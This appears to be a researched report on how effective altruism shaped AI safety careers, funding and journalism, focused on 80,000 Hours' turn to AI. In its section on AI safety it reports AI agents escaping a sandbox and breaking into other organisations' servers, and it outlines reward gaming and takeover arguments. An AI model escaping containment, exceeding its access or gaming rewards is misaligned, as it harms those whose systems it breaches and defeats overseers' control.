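# Effective altruism's influence on journalism and career choice in AI safety

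## What are effective altruism and AI safety, and how are they connected?

Effective altruism is a movement and a set of ideas about using evidence and reasoning to do the most good with money and careers. AI safety is technical and policy work to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence (AI). Effective altruists are mostly concerned with harm from very capable systems that do not exist yet. Neither effective altruism nor AI safety is part of the other, but effective altruists have funded AI safety and recruited people for it for more than a decade, and some have also written or paid for journalism about it. The movement has therefore had a chance to shape who works on AI safety and what the public reads about it, though people disagree about how much it has done so.

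### Effective altruism

The name "effective altruism" dates from 3 December 2011, when seventeen people setting up a charity in Oxford voted to call it the Centre for Effective Altruism. They included the philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord. In 2009, Ord had started Giving What We Can, a society whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to effective charities. MacAskill and Benjamin Todd, another of the seventeen, had just founded 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that researches which careers do the most good and gives free advice on them. Its name refers to the rough length of a working life.

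In *The Definition of Effective Altruism*, MacAskill (2019) divides effective altruism into two projects. The first is to use evidence and careful reasoning to work out how to do the most good with a given unit of resources, and the second is to act on the findings. MacAskill takes "the good" to mean wellbeing, at least as a first approximation, and counts everyone's wellbeing equally. Formally, if two worlds contain the same finite set of people, and everyone in the first can be paired one-to-one with someone in the second who is exactly as well off, then the two worlds are equally good, regardless of which people are better or worse off.

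The definition is silent on how much anyone must give. MacAskill left that out partly because 80 percent of the movement's leaders, in a 2015 survey, wanted no such requirement. He had earlier rejected two further readings. Effective altruism, wrote MacAskill (2017), in *Effective Altruism*, does not oblige people to maximise the good at the cost of all their own projects, and it does not permit them to break moral constraints for the greater good. This is an insider's definition, and he wrote it partly to appeal to people with many different moral views. Ordinary members seem to hold something more demanding: in a 2017 survey of 1,843 of them, 56.5 percent thought of effective altruism as a duty or obligation and 37.7 percent as an opportunity. (Anyone who wanted to could answer, so the figures are only suggestive.)

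An hour of work is a resource just as a dollar is, which is why the movement offers career advice at all.

### Longtermism and existential risk

Much of the early giving went to global health, for example to bednets against malaria. By 2017 MacAskill was listing extreme poverty, farm animal welfare and the risk of human extinction as typical causes. Extinction risk is on that list largely because of longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a moral priority because so many people may live in it. Before MacAskill proposed the word in October 2017, people with this concern mostly called themselves "interested in x-risk reduction", which was clumsy and slightly inaccurate, since there are other ways to improve the far future.

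Longtermism needs three premises: that future people matter as much as present ones, that there could be a vast number of them, and that actions today can predictably make their lives better or worse. The first extends the pairing argument from persons to times. If everyone in a world were moved to a different century and each life stayed as good as it was, the world would be no better or worse. Many economists would disagree. They often discount future wellbeing by something like 1.5 percent a year simply because it is in the future. At that rate, a life five hundred years away counts for about 1/1,700 as much as a life today, and nearly all of the longtermist's concern disappears. The third premise is a factual claim, and someone can care about people in the year 3000 while doubting that anyone now can do much for them.

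An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, such as a worldwide dictatorship that could never fall. For a longtermist, these risks have enormous stakes. MacAskill writes of the loss of "hundreds of trillions of future lives". If extinction would prevent just one hundred trillion lives, an action that lowers its chance by one in a million saves a hundred million lives on average. Counting only the eight billion or so people now alive, it saves about eight thousand. This calculation assumes that tiny chances of huge benefits deserve their full mathematical weight, which MacAskill treats as an open question in philosophy.

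People can also be concerned about existential risk without accepting longtermism. If the chance of extinction this century were 1 percent, that would mean eighty million expected deaths among people alive today. A person may therefore work on existential risk for the sake of their own children without having a view about the far future.

### AI safety

The focus on AI depends on a further claim, that AI is one of the likelier causes of such a catastrophe. Its best-known statement is *Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The argument concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, and runs roughly as follows. As AI systems become more capable, they get better at pursuing distant goals through long series of actions without supervision. Developers find it hard to give them exactly the intended goals;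 smaller systems have already learned to collect their reward in ways their designers did not want. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, so systems with different goals would all have a reason to acquire them. A system that was more capable than people and had slightly wrong goals might then take control from them, and they might never get it back.

Each step can be disputed. In 2015 the computer scientist Andrew Ng compared such fears to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. A longtermist who agreed with Ng would have no reason to work on AI rather than pandemics or nuclear war. Ng's comparison is less apt now in one respect, because some of the feared behaviour has happened. In 2026 AI agents at OpenAI escaped from a sandbox, a sealed-off test environment, and broke into the servers of several organisations. That is far from human extinction, and people who accept these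 facts disagree about how much further such systems could go.

The meaning of "AI safety" is disputed. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) describe three definitions. The broadest covers any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, including work on biased algorithms, privacy or misinformation. In practice, many researchers and organisations use a much narrower definition, limited to catastrophic harm from future systems. Others treat AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, which identifies and manages hazards in engineered systems. This third definition would exclude most philosophy and much policy work. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue for the broadest definition on practical grounds, because a field's boundary affects which researchers count as experts and whom policymakers listen to.

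Effective altruists generally use the narrow meaning of "AI safety". The choice of definition affects any count of people in the field, since a specialist on facial recognition and privacy is an AI safety researcher only under the broader one.

### How the two became connected

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI without formal academic training, had been making arguments similar to Bostrom's since the early 2000s. In 2009 he started LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning well whose regulars call themselves rationalists. Some of effective altruism's early members came from LessWrong. Bostrom directed the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at the University of Oxford. Ord became a research fellow at the institute in 2014, the year *Superintelligence* came out. After the book appeared, Elon Musk, Bill Gates and Stephen Hawking voiced similar concerns.

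Large grants followed quickly. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, awarded $6.5 million for research on keeping AI safe and beneficial, mostly from a donation by Musk. Coefficient Giving (2025), a grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, also dates its AI safety funding to 2015 and claims to have "jumpstarted" the field. This is plausible as a claim about money, but it gives the grantmaker too much credit for the field's ideas, given what Yudkowsky and Bostrom had already written.

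The field also needed research that ordinary machine learning scientists could do. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic, and several colleagues, listed problems of this kind: how to stop a system from doing unintended damage during a task, how to keep it from gaming its reward, how people can supervise work they cannot fully check, how a system can try new actions safely, and what happens when it meets conditions unlike those it trained on. None of these problems depends on any view about the far future.

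MacAskill credits the effective altruism community with "significant impetus and support" for making technical AI safety a mainstream area of machine learning in 2016. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) says that effective altruism has "heavily influenced" the field's course. These remarks are limited evidence of the movement's influence, because MacAskill helped found it, the paper's remark comes from a short historical sketch, and neither remark involves a measurement.

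AI safety has other roots too. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1949 that machines that learn from experience might act against their makers' wishes. In 2008 and 2009 a panel of the main American association of AI researchers studied the long-term effects of AI. Its members were sceptical of the more radical predictions but wanted more research on preventing unexpected behaviour in complex systems. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, introduced the phrase "AI safety engineering" in 2011. *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (2021) traces the field to two concerns, the old idea of a "technological singularity" and the newer use of machine learning in critical infrastructure. The second concern would have arisen without effective altruism.

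The concern now extends beyond the movement. In two surveys of AI researchers, the median respondent put a 5 percent probability on an outcome as bad as human extinction. AI Impacts, which ran those surveys, has taken money from donors who worry about this risk, so a separate 2022 survey of researchers in natural language processing is a useful check. In that survey, 37 percent agreed at least weakly that AI decisions could plausibly lead to a catastrophe on the scale of an all-out nuclear war.

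Many people who work on AI safety do not consider themselves effective altruists, and some firmly reject the label. They may have entered the field through computer science or security, may dislike the movement's moral philosophy, or may want to avoid being associated with its reputation since 2022. Working on AI safety is therefore weak evidence that effective altruism led someone to the field.

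### The funders

Coefficient Giving is the main funder. It directs the giving of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and has helped them give away more than $4 billion. It grew out of a partnership between their foundation, Good Ventures, and the charity evaluator GiveWell, and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). Besides AI safety, it funds global health, animal rights and the effective altruism community itself, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy.

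Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype, gives much of his money through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. This is a "virtual fund", in which a changing group of assessors recommends grants and the donors pay them. It began in 2019 with about $2 million that originally came from Tallinn, and it expects to distribute $63.64 million from its main 2026 round, more than twice the upper end of its estimate. Many of the 2026 grants list Moskovitz as a second source alongside Tallinn, so the field's two best-known donors now fund some of the same organisations.

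The Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn co-founded, makes grants and also campaigns on AI policy. Its largest gift came in 2021 from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. The Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund is much smaller and supports projects that build the movement, such as local groups and advice services.

These funders also fund one another and repeatedly support the same few grantees. In one 2019 round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $280,000 for 80,000 Hours, $260,000 for LessWrong and $130,000 for the Future of Life Institute. In 2021 it recommended that Tallinn give $699,000 to the Infrastructure Fund.

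Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was another large donor for most of 2022. He had said that he was making money to give it away, and he had already donated to 80,000 Hours. In February 2022 his foundation launched the FTX Future Fund to support longtermist projects, including AI safety. Nick Beckstead, one of the seventeen people who had chosen the movement's name, ran the fund, and MacAskill advised it. The fund committed more than $100 million within months.

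In November 2022, customers rushed to withdraw their deposits from FTX, which could not pay them. The Future Fund's staff resigned on 10 November and warned that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its grants. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. A year later, a jury convicted Bankman-Fried, the movement's most famous donor, of fraud. Organisations that had planned around his money had to look elsewhere for funding, often to Open Philanthropy.

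### Career advice and journalism

80,000 Hours is the movement's main source of career advice, and it now puts problems from advanced AI first. The two most important organisations in journalism are Future Perfect and the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism. Future Perfect is a section of the American news site Vox that started in 2018 and chooses its subjects in the spirit of effective altruism. The Tarbell Center is a nonprofit that trains journalists to cover AI and helps pay for their work. Tallinn is one of its donors.

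Effective altruism influences career choice when it leads someone to enter AI safety, or to take a particular job in it, instead of what they would otherwise have done. It influences journalism when its ideas or money lead a newsroom to cover an AI story it would otherwise have left alone, or to cover a story differently.

Both definitions depend on counterfactual impact, the difference an action makes compared with what would have happened without it. This is hard to observe. A graduate who joins a safety team after reading 80,000 Hours might have applied anyway, and if she had not applied, the team might have hired someone nearly as good. An editor with a Tarbell-funded reporter might have found money for the salary elsewhere. Even a story that would not have run without the funding can have few readers.

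## Why did effective altruist career advice come to put AI first?

80,000 Hours came to put AI first by applying a general method for comparing careers. It considered how much good one more person could do on a given problem, and then how well a particular person would do the work. Around 2016 the organisation judged that advanced AI could do enormous harm and that hardly anyone was trying to prevent it, so it put AI at the top of its list of problems. It kept researching careers in many other areas until March 2025, when it decided to concentrate on AI. Several of the effective altruists who objected to that decision agreed that AI was important.

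### Replaceability

The founders' early advice relied heavily on counterfactual impact. 80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) illustrates the idea with a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations. If she had turned the job down, the hospital would probably have hired another surgeon, who would have saved many of the same patients. If the replacement would have saved 95 of them (an invented figure), her counterfactual impact is five lives. 80,000 Hours called this the replaceability argument.

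The argument favoured earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job to donate much of the salary. A bank that loses one applicant will hire another, but the second applicant probably won't give half of his pay to charity. Nearly all of the donations therefore depend on the donor taking the job, whereas another surgeon would have done most of the surgeon's operations. The argument also seemed to excuse jobs that do some harm, since someone else would have done the same harm.

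80,000 Hours had come to put less weight on replaceability by July 2015. When a good candidate turns down a skilled job, the employer often leaves the post empty because there is no suitable substitute. 80,000 Hours also thought that people were misusing the argument to ignore the direct harm of certain jobs, for instance in finance. Both points made direct work (doing research, policy or charity work instead of funding it) more attractive. They apply especially well to a small, specialised field such as AI safety in 2015, where an employer might have had no second candidate. People still disagree about how much replaceability matters for jobs at AI companies.

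### Scale, neglectedness and solvability

Replaceability doesn't help much in choosing between work on malaria and work on AI. For that choice, 80,000 Hours uses a framework with three factors. Holden Karnofsky, then at GiveWell, devised the first version around 2013, and the mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt made it quantitative in late 2014. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* defines scale as how much good it would do to solve the whole problem, and solvability as the fraction of the problem that doubling the resources would solve. Neglectedness depends on how many resources the problem already receives, because an extra person adds proportionally more when there are fewer.

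As fractions, the three factors multiply like this:

$$\frac{\text{good done}}{\text{\% of problem solved}} \times \frac{\text{\% of problem solved}}{\text{\% more resources}} \times \frac{\text{\% more resources}}{\text{extra person}} = \frac{\text{good done}}{\text{extra person}}$$

The percentage of the problem solved is the denominator of the first fraction and the numerator of the second, so it cancels, as does the percentage increase in resources. This leaves the good that one extra person does, which is what someone choosing a career wants to know. The equation is true whatever the facts are, so it cannot by itself rank one problem above another. People use it because they find three separate guesses easier to make and compare than one large guess.

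80,000 Hours at first scored solvability on a qualitative scale, but later defined it by how much of a problem would be solved if the resources devoted to it were doubled. Doubling the resources might remove 10 to 100 percent of the damage from an easy problem, but solve only another 1 percent of a hard one.

An example with invented numbers shows how the framework can put AI first. Problem A is a disease that will kill ten million people unless someone solves it. 50,000 people work on it, and doubling that number would solve 20 percent of the problem. Problem B is a 1 percent chance that AI kills all eight billion people, or eighty million expected deaths. Only 2,000 people work on it, and doubling that number would solve 1 percent of the problem. For simplicity, each added person contributes an equal share of the gain from doubling.

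| | Problem A (disease) | Problem B (AI) | Problem B with a lower guess for solvability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved per 1% of the problem solved | 100,000 | 800,000 | 800,000 |
| % of the problem solved per 1% more people | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.0005 |
| % more people from one extra worker | 0.002 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Lives saved per extra worker | 40 | 400 | 20 |

With the first set of guesses, an extra worker does ten times as much good on AI as on the disease, even though AI is by far the harder problem. The last column changes only one guess, so that doubling the AI workforce would solve 0.05 percent of the problem instead of 1 percent. An extra worker then does twice as much good on the disease. The two problems tie at 0.1 percent. I doubt anyone can distinguish these values with confidence, since nobody has a record of averted AI catastrophes to learn from.

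This uncertainty matters much less for longtermists. If human extinction would also prevent a hundred trillion future lives, the scale of Problem B grows about 12,500 times, and even the lower guess gives 250,000 lives per extra worker. 80,000 Hours aims to do the most good "over the long term", so it could be badly wrong about solvability and still rank AI first. To reach the same ranking, someone who counts only people alive today needs a fairly optimistic view of what AI safety researchers can achieve.

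*Against neglectedness*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, argues that 80,000 Hours gives neglectedness too much weight. Neglectedness matters because of diminishing returns, since the first people in a field can take the most useful projects. If each doubling of a field's workforce solves the same share of the problem, one more person in a field of 20,000 achieves a tenth as much as one more person in a field of 2,000. Some fields don't work like this. A lone researcher in a nearly empty field may achieve little for lack of colleagues, data and employers, and the tenth researcher may be more useful than the first.

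If returns do diminish, the case for working on AI should weaken as people follow the advice. In the example, if ten times as many people worked on Problem B, the benefit of an extra worker would fall from 400 lives to 40, the same as for the disease. New evidence that AI is more dangerous, or that safety work succeeds, could offset this, but a ranking from 2016 can't be assumed to hold now that the field has grown.

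### Personal fit and career capital

The framework describes an average extra worker, but people differ in what they are good at. In *Your Biggest Lever*, a May 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, Todd compares jobs on five things: impact, career capital, personal fit, other factors in job satisfaction, and how much the job teaches a person about which careers suit them. Career capital covers skills, connections, credentials and character. Personal fit means how good someone would be at a job compared with other people.

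A person may do more good working on a lower-ranked problem if it suits them better. Suppose a doctor would be fifteen times as effective as the average worker on the disease but only average on AI. On the first set of guesses, she would save 600 lives by working on the disease and 400 by working on AI. This is why 80,000 Hours can call AI the most pressing problem and still say that some people who want to maximise their impact should work on something else.

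The value of career capital depends on how long someone has to use it. Todd told The Cognitive Revolution that someone who spends a year becoming 20 percent more productive makes up for that year in roughly four or five years, so the training is worthwhile even for a person who plans only five years ahead. If the person does no other work during the training year, it takes slightly longer, six years in all, because they need five years at the higher productivity to make up for the lost one. Still, many people could raise their usefulness by far more than 20 percent, for example by retraining in machine learning or moving into policy.

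### From earning to give to AI

Todd and other Oxford students gave the first talk on these ideas in 2010, to about 24 people. By Todd's count, about six of the audience eventually changed their lives completely, and several urged the speakers to start an organisation. 80,000 Hours followed in 2011. Its early advice gave a prominent place to earning to give, which surprised outsiders most because it made a career in banking look better than one in a charity.

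By mid-2015 the organisation thought that only a small proportion of people should earn to give for the long term. One reason was its retreat from replaceability, and another was the money already available from large donors. In 80,000 Hours' *Benjamin Todd on what the effective altruism community most needs*, Todd divides the movement's history into stages by their scarcest resource. When a few very rich donors support a field, another donor with a good salary adds proportionally less, and a skilled person who can spend the money well adds more. Coefficient Giving's arrival in AI safety in 2015 fits this pattern.

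AI had interested the founders from early on, partly because they knew Bostrom at Oxford. At first they had only a very general argument that computing power was growing and would someday suffice for human-level AI, which would matter enormously even if it took fifty years. Three events made the argument more concrete. Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, OpenAI started in December 2015, and in March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. Todd took AlphaGo as evidence that deep learning, the technique behind it, would produce further breakthroughs. In 2016 he published what he calls a small call to arms, urging people to consider working on AI.

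80,000 Hours' *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* dates AI's place at the top of the problem list to 2016. Widespread scepticism about the danger had helped to put it there, because neglected problems score higher in the three-factor formula. Todd cites Ng's remark about overpopulation on Mars to show how neglected the problem was. Counting that neglect in AI's favour is reasonable only if the sceptics were wrong, since otherwise the field was small because there was little to do.

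Todd did not move into AI himself when he called on others to do so. He told 80,000 Hours that he had expected to do more good by building effective altruism, since a community that wants to do good in general can change causes and could bring in more people than just him. He now "almost" wishes he had moved to AI then, because many who did so hold senior posts in nonprofits, safety teams and governments.

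Bankman-Fried was once the best-known example of earning to give. MacAskill had suggested the idea to him when he was an undergraduate, and 80,000 Hours held him up as a model until FTX collapsed. His case shows a weakness in the early reasoning, because a replacement would not have done the same harm to FTX's customers anyway. But the collapse cannot explain the turn to direct work, which came seven years earlier.

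The effect on the rest of the advice is less clear. Michaelson's *Benjamin Todd* credits Todd with "long, serious self-examination" after the scandal but gives no details. One forum reader noticed that 80,000 Hours had later given more prominence to factory farming and war between great powers, and took this as a retreat from the all-in longtermism of the FTX years, though any such retreat was short. The loss of a huge donor should also have made ordinary donors more valuable again, because money was scarcer. But in May 2026 the speakers on The Cognitive Revolution concluded that ambitious projects had plenty of funding, which again favours direct work.

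### The change of March 2025

In March 2025, 80,000 Hours announced that its new effort would go towards "safely navigating the transition to a world with AGI". It said that AGI might come much sooner than most of its staff would have predicted five years earlier, that people could still influence it before laws and norms became fixed, and that 80,000 Hours was well placed to bring more people into the work.

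After the change, 80,000 Hours would do little or no research on careers unrelated to AI and publish almost no new articles about them. It would also do less to build the effective altruism community. Jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate would need to meet a higher standard to appear on its job board, and most new podcast episodes would be about AI. Advisers already prioritized people interested in AI risk, so their work changed less.

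The organisation kept its existing articles and general career guide online, and went ahead with turning the guide into a book. Biosecurity remained in scope where it overlaps with AI. Staff judged new work by how much it would "help make AI go better", whether or not it was about AI. A podcast guest from another field could meet that standard by attracting a large audience.

80,000 Hours wrote on the forum that it was plausible that AI companies would develop AGI by 2030. Its website had the same wording until January 2026, when 80,000 Hours changed the timeline there to "within the next decade" but left the forum post alone. In a note on the website, 80,000 Hours explains that its staff still find AGI by 2030 plausible but now think it more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035. They give neither period a probability above one half.

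This change of view is real but modest. A delay of a few years barely affects the argument that AI is the most important problem. It matters more to an individual's career plans, because someone who expects to be useful in 2033 has time for a degree or a first job in government that someone aiming for 2028 would skip.

The original evidence for 2030 included a forecast from Metaculus, a website where people predict future events. David, a reader, objected that an AI could meet the question's conditions by passing some coding and general knowledge tests, assembling a model car and imitating a person in conversation, none of which would show that it could replace an office worker. Niel Bowerman, the chief executive of 80,000 Hours, agreed that the forecast was "a mediocre proxy". He had included it mainly to show how far opinion had moved. The predicted date shifted from the late 2050s to 2030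 between March 2022 and March 2025, which is good evidence that expectations changed but weaker evidence about AGI itself.

### The dispute over the change

The announcement drew dozens of comments. Many readers welcomed it, and some had worried that effective altruist organisations would react too slowly to AI. The main complaint was that the movement was losing its neutral career adviser. Rocky, one of the commenters, pointed out that 80,000 Hours had spent thirteen years building its advice, its reputation and its position in search results, which a new organisation could not quickly copy. She wanted it to start a separate AI service and keep the broad one under the old name. (80,000 Hours had never been neutral in the sense of ranking all problems equally, but it had helped people who disagreed with its ranking.)

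Another reader made the complaint by arguing that effective altruism should have an organisation that gives career advice across causes, and that 80,000 Hours should be that organisation because it is the best placed. A third reader replied that the movement also urgently needs a strong organisation for AI careers, and that 80,000 Hours is the best placed to be that one too. Both arguments are valid, but 80,000 Hours has too little staff time to follow both, so the disagreement comes down to which gap somebody else could fill sooner.

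Staff replied that they had considered a second website and might still create one. Arden Koehler, who ran the web programme, leaned against it because a new site would take time to find an audience and the existing one did not convey how soon AGI might arrive. She also argued that being impartial between causes means following the evidence to the most pressing one and telling readers about it. I think she is right about what impartiality means, but it doesn't follow that a broad adviser would do less good, which is the claim Rocky and others disputed.

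The new position created a practical problem for university groups. Noah, an organiser at the University of Chicago, said his group ended its introductory course by asking students to sign up for advice from 80,000 Hours. The organisers were already uneasy about this because the advice leaned towards AI, and they now expected to stop asking. Another commenter feared "a bit of a bait and switch". Staff suggested giving students a choice of several advisers and explaining where 80,000 Hours might be less helpful. One reader thought the new position was an improvement because students could now see where the advice was likely to lead.

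The strongest objection, in my view, is that even if AI comes first, a narrower organisation may recruit fewer people to work on it or fund it. Romain, who had managed the French translation of the career guide, came across effective altruism while looking for general advice on doing good. He thought he would have skipped a website about AI, yet years later the largest share of his donations went to AI. When Nick Laing, another critic, made a similar point, Bowerman replied that the purpose of 80,000 Hours was to help solve the world's most pressing problems, not to get people into effective altruism. Laing answered that it did so anyway, and 80,000 Hours itself cites a survey that supports him, in which it was the biggest single entry point into the movement.

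Koehler accepted that the audience might shrink. She hoped to reach new people, such as older professionals who respond to urgency, and she thought that careers differ so much in impact that a smaller audience could still do more good. Chana Messinger, a newer staff member, called the loss of newcomers "definitely a hit" but doubted that AI would still strike people as abstract. Neither had figures for how many people 80,000 Hours would gain or lose. The organization planned to keep its general branding about careers that do good and test different ways of presenting its focus on AI.

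Some people drawn to other causes would go to Animal Advocacy Careers or to Probably Good, which covers many causes. The Centre for Effective Altruism also promised to keep promoting the movement's general principles and to help fill gaps. But Laing felt that the announcement sidelined people in global health and animal welfare. Bowerman apologised for the hurt and said he was "incredibly grateful" for their work. A commenter named Zach, who worked on AI full-time, objected that AI is the top priority only for people who accept longtermism or something like it. Koehler disagreed, though she allowed that putting AI first might require some concern for future people. The worked example above suggests that Zach is partly right, because the ranking depends heavily on solvability if future people are left out.

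There was little sign of wider consultation before the decision. 80,000 Hours presented the change as settled, and one reader who broadly accepted it would have liked more warning. Messinger told Zach that the organisation had been discussing the idea for more than a year. Its staff said they had published the strategy so that others could judge it and adjust their own plans. Publishing it then helped with coordination but came too late for others to influence the choice. Laing complained more about candour, because the announcement hardly mentioned the likely downsides for the movement. Koehler, who had reviewed the draft, wished she had done more to show that the staff had weighed them.

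80,000 Hours also didn't say what would make it reverse course. It promised to identify signs that the strategy was going wrong and respond quickly to them, but it set a "reasonably high threshold" for changing its approach. When it revised the timeline in 2026, it left this passage on its website and still named no signs. A reader had asked what would happen to its credibility if AI progress levelled off. Koehler conceded that its reputation might suffer but said she would still feel good about having expressed an uncertain view honestly. That's a fair answer about honesty, but a published test, such as a fall in the number of people moving into useful jobs, would have let outsiders judge whether the strategy was working.

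A few critics thought the new strategy too optimistic about AI. Geoffrey Miller saw no credible way for the transition to AGI to go well and wanted 80,000 Hours to campaign for stopping it. Koehler replied that work on how a long pause could succeed was within scope. She was less pessimistic than Miller about making AGI safe, but had less hope than he did of persuading the whole world to give up such a profitable technology.

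### Todd's advice under three timelines

Todd (2026) gives the fullest recent account of the method in *80,000 Hours*, a rewritten edition of the career guide, which Penguin published in May. The book's top recommendations are to prevent people from losing control of AI systems and to prevent AI from concentrating power in a few hands. Zershaaneh Qureshi, who interviewed Todd for 80,000 Hours, describes the book's advice as an average over possible futures. In interviews, Todd separates those futures into three scenarios.

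The short timeline is the one that people at the leading AI companies predict. Within a few years, the companies build an AI system that can do AI research, many copies of it speed up further research, and AGI arrives around 2028 to 2030. Todd says that Qureshi and other listeners should take this seriously, partly because forecasters with good records told him in February 2026 that there was a 10 percent chance of automated AI research that year. On this timeline, people should do whatever would help most in the next couple of years. This advice suits people who are already established, such as senior officials and experienced engineers, because they have less to gain from further training.

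On the medium timeline, the companies are somewhat too optimistic. Shortages of computer chips slow progress, automated research arrives in the early 2030s, and the most powerful systems may not come until late that decade. Todd thinks most students and recent graduates should plan for something like this. Someone who has spent ten years rising through government might be able to help 10 or 100 times as much as a new graduate, so several years of preparation can be worth the risk of arriving too late.

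In the long timeline, AI progress plateaus because current methods stop improving or companies can no longer afford the computing power to improve them, and AGI is several decades away. The usual career advice would then apply, which is to try different kinds of work, build skills and contacts for a decade or two, and use them later. Todd considers this timeline possible but would not bet on it.

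People don't know which timeline they are on, so they have to compare bets. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a student gives the short timeline a 30 percent chance and the medium one 50 percent, and that preparing would make her ten times as useful on the medium timeline. Preparing is then worth 0.5 × 10 = 5 units, and acting at once is worth 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 units. Acting at once becomes the better bet if help on the short timeline is more than about 17 times as valuable as the same help on the medium one. Help on the short timeline might be more valuable, because fewer people would be ready to give it. The true threshold is lower than 17, because acting at once would also do some good on the medium timeline.

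Todd's compromise is to plan for a date somewhat later than the short timeline. A person's ability to help rises with experience, while each unit of help becomes less valuable as more people enter the field. He told 80,000 Hours that the best year to help is where the two curves cross, though if impact is ability multiplied by the value of help, it is the year when ability is growing by the same percentage as the value is falling. Few people could estimate either rate, but Todd gave The Cognitive Revolution a simpler practical rule, that everyone should plan over at least five to ten years because there will probably still be useful things to do after AGI arrives.

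Despite the 2025 change, Todd intends most of the book for readers with any view about causes, and his own ranking of problems takes up a fairly small part of it. He also urges people not to rule out AI just because it doesn't interest them yet. He gives the example of Jess Whittlestone, an Oxford philosophy student who wanted to continue in philosophy of mind but couldn't see how it would do much good. She tried evidence-based policy at the Behavioural Insights Team, a British organisation, then moved into AI ethics and eventually led AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank. Todd says she now finds the subject fascinating, although one success story cannot show how often this happens.

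## How does 80,000 Hours move people into AI safety jobs?

The 80,000 Hours website gets millions of visits a year. The organisation also offers a newsletter, books, career advice by video call, a job board and a headhunting service, all free to the user. It knows of a few hundred people who found a job or similar post through its services. It aims these services at English-speaking students and professionals, typically aged 18 to 45, who are unusually able and open to thinking impartially about how to do good (80,000 Hours, 2026).

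An imaginary software engineer, aged 26, worries about AI but has never heard of effective altruism. She could skip most of these services or use them in another order, but this example follows her through all of them to show who chooses whom at each step.

### The website, newsletter and free books

The engineer probably starts on the website. In its review of 2023 to mid-2025, 80,000 Hours counted 6.6 million visits in 2024 and 157,000 hours of reading. Visits therefore averaged just under a minute and a half, and at most one in seven could have lasted ten minutes. The site's menu links to AI careers, and its list of core problems starts with loss of control over AI and extreme concentration of power and ends with factory farming, global health and climate change.

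80,000 Hours' *How to Pivot to AI Safety Without Restarting Your Career* tells readers who doubt that they have anything to offer that helping AI go well is a goal, not a set of skills. The writer, who used to edit work on religion and medieval history, suggests that they first look for the AI safety version of their current job, such as marketing, event planning or government work. Other articles urge the move more strongly. In *It's still up to us in 2027*, a podcast episode that 80,000 Hours also published in writing, Rodriguez recalls that she used to answer "Yeah, maybe" when friends asked whether they should move into AI safety. She now urges people to switch if they expect AI to surpass humans within a year or two.

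At this stage 80,000 Hours turns nobody away, because an extra reader costs it almost nothing. Readers decide whether to continue after reading what its writers have chosen to emphasise. By the end of 2024 its newsletter had 562,535 subscribers, twice as many as two years earlier, and 80,000 Hours gave away 32,312 books that year.

Advertising produced part of that growth. Between 2023 and mid-2025, 80,000 Hours spent $4.8 million on social media advertisements and on paying YouTube creators to mention it. On average, the results met or exceeded its expectations, but an internal analysis in the second quarter of 2025 suggested that the advertisements cost too much for each especially promising person they attracted. 80,000 Hours then planned to cut its marketing budget from about $3 million a year to $1 million and put more effort into video and other content that people find for themselves.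 It kept the book giveaway.

The cut had visible effects. In 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* for the second half of 2025, the organisation blamed it for slower newsletter growth and fewer website visits. Neither is necessarily a loss, if the missing subscribers were people who would never have changed jobs. The episode is a good reason to distrust audience size as a measure of success, since 80,000 Hours had bought a large audience and then decided that it was paying too much for the part it wanted. (It still has a small team for paid marketing, which added a member in late 2025.)

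### Advising

Suppose the engineer now applies to speak to an adviser. The form takes about ten minutes. Huon Porteous, who runs the advising team, says it has only two substantive questions: which problems the applicant thinks are most pressing, and which careers she is considering.

Software first assesses applications for 80,000 Hours' free career advice. According to *Get free, personalised advice on your highest-impact career*, staff developed the software's criteria from more than 20,000 applications they had reviewed by hand and more than 6,000 calls. When staff are highly confident that the software's decision matches what they would decide, it may take effect without anyone reading the application. In many other cases a person reviews the application, and applicants can ask for a second look.

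80,000 Hours wants advisees who make social impact a main career goal, think about it analytically, know the basic ideas in its career guide and could excel in a demanding job. It also looks for interest in its top problems, "especially mitigating risks from AI". Porteous says people interested mainly in other problems can still get a call but face a higher bar. This makes advisees' later careers hard to interpret, because if many of them end up in AI safety, one reason is that 80,000 Hours favoured applicants who were already heading there.

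80,000 Hours received 9,444 applications for advising in 2024 and held 1,317 calls, about one for every seven applications. *Our advisors want to talk with more people than ever before* (2022) said the organisation had spoken to about half of its applicants in 2021, but its later figures for that year, 831 calls and 2,193 applications, give 38 percent. Based on those later figures, applications more than quadrupled between 2021 and 2024, while calls rose by about 60 percent.

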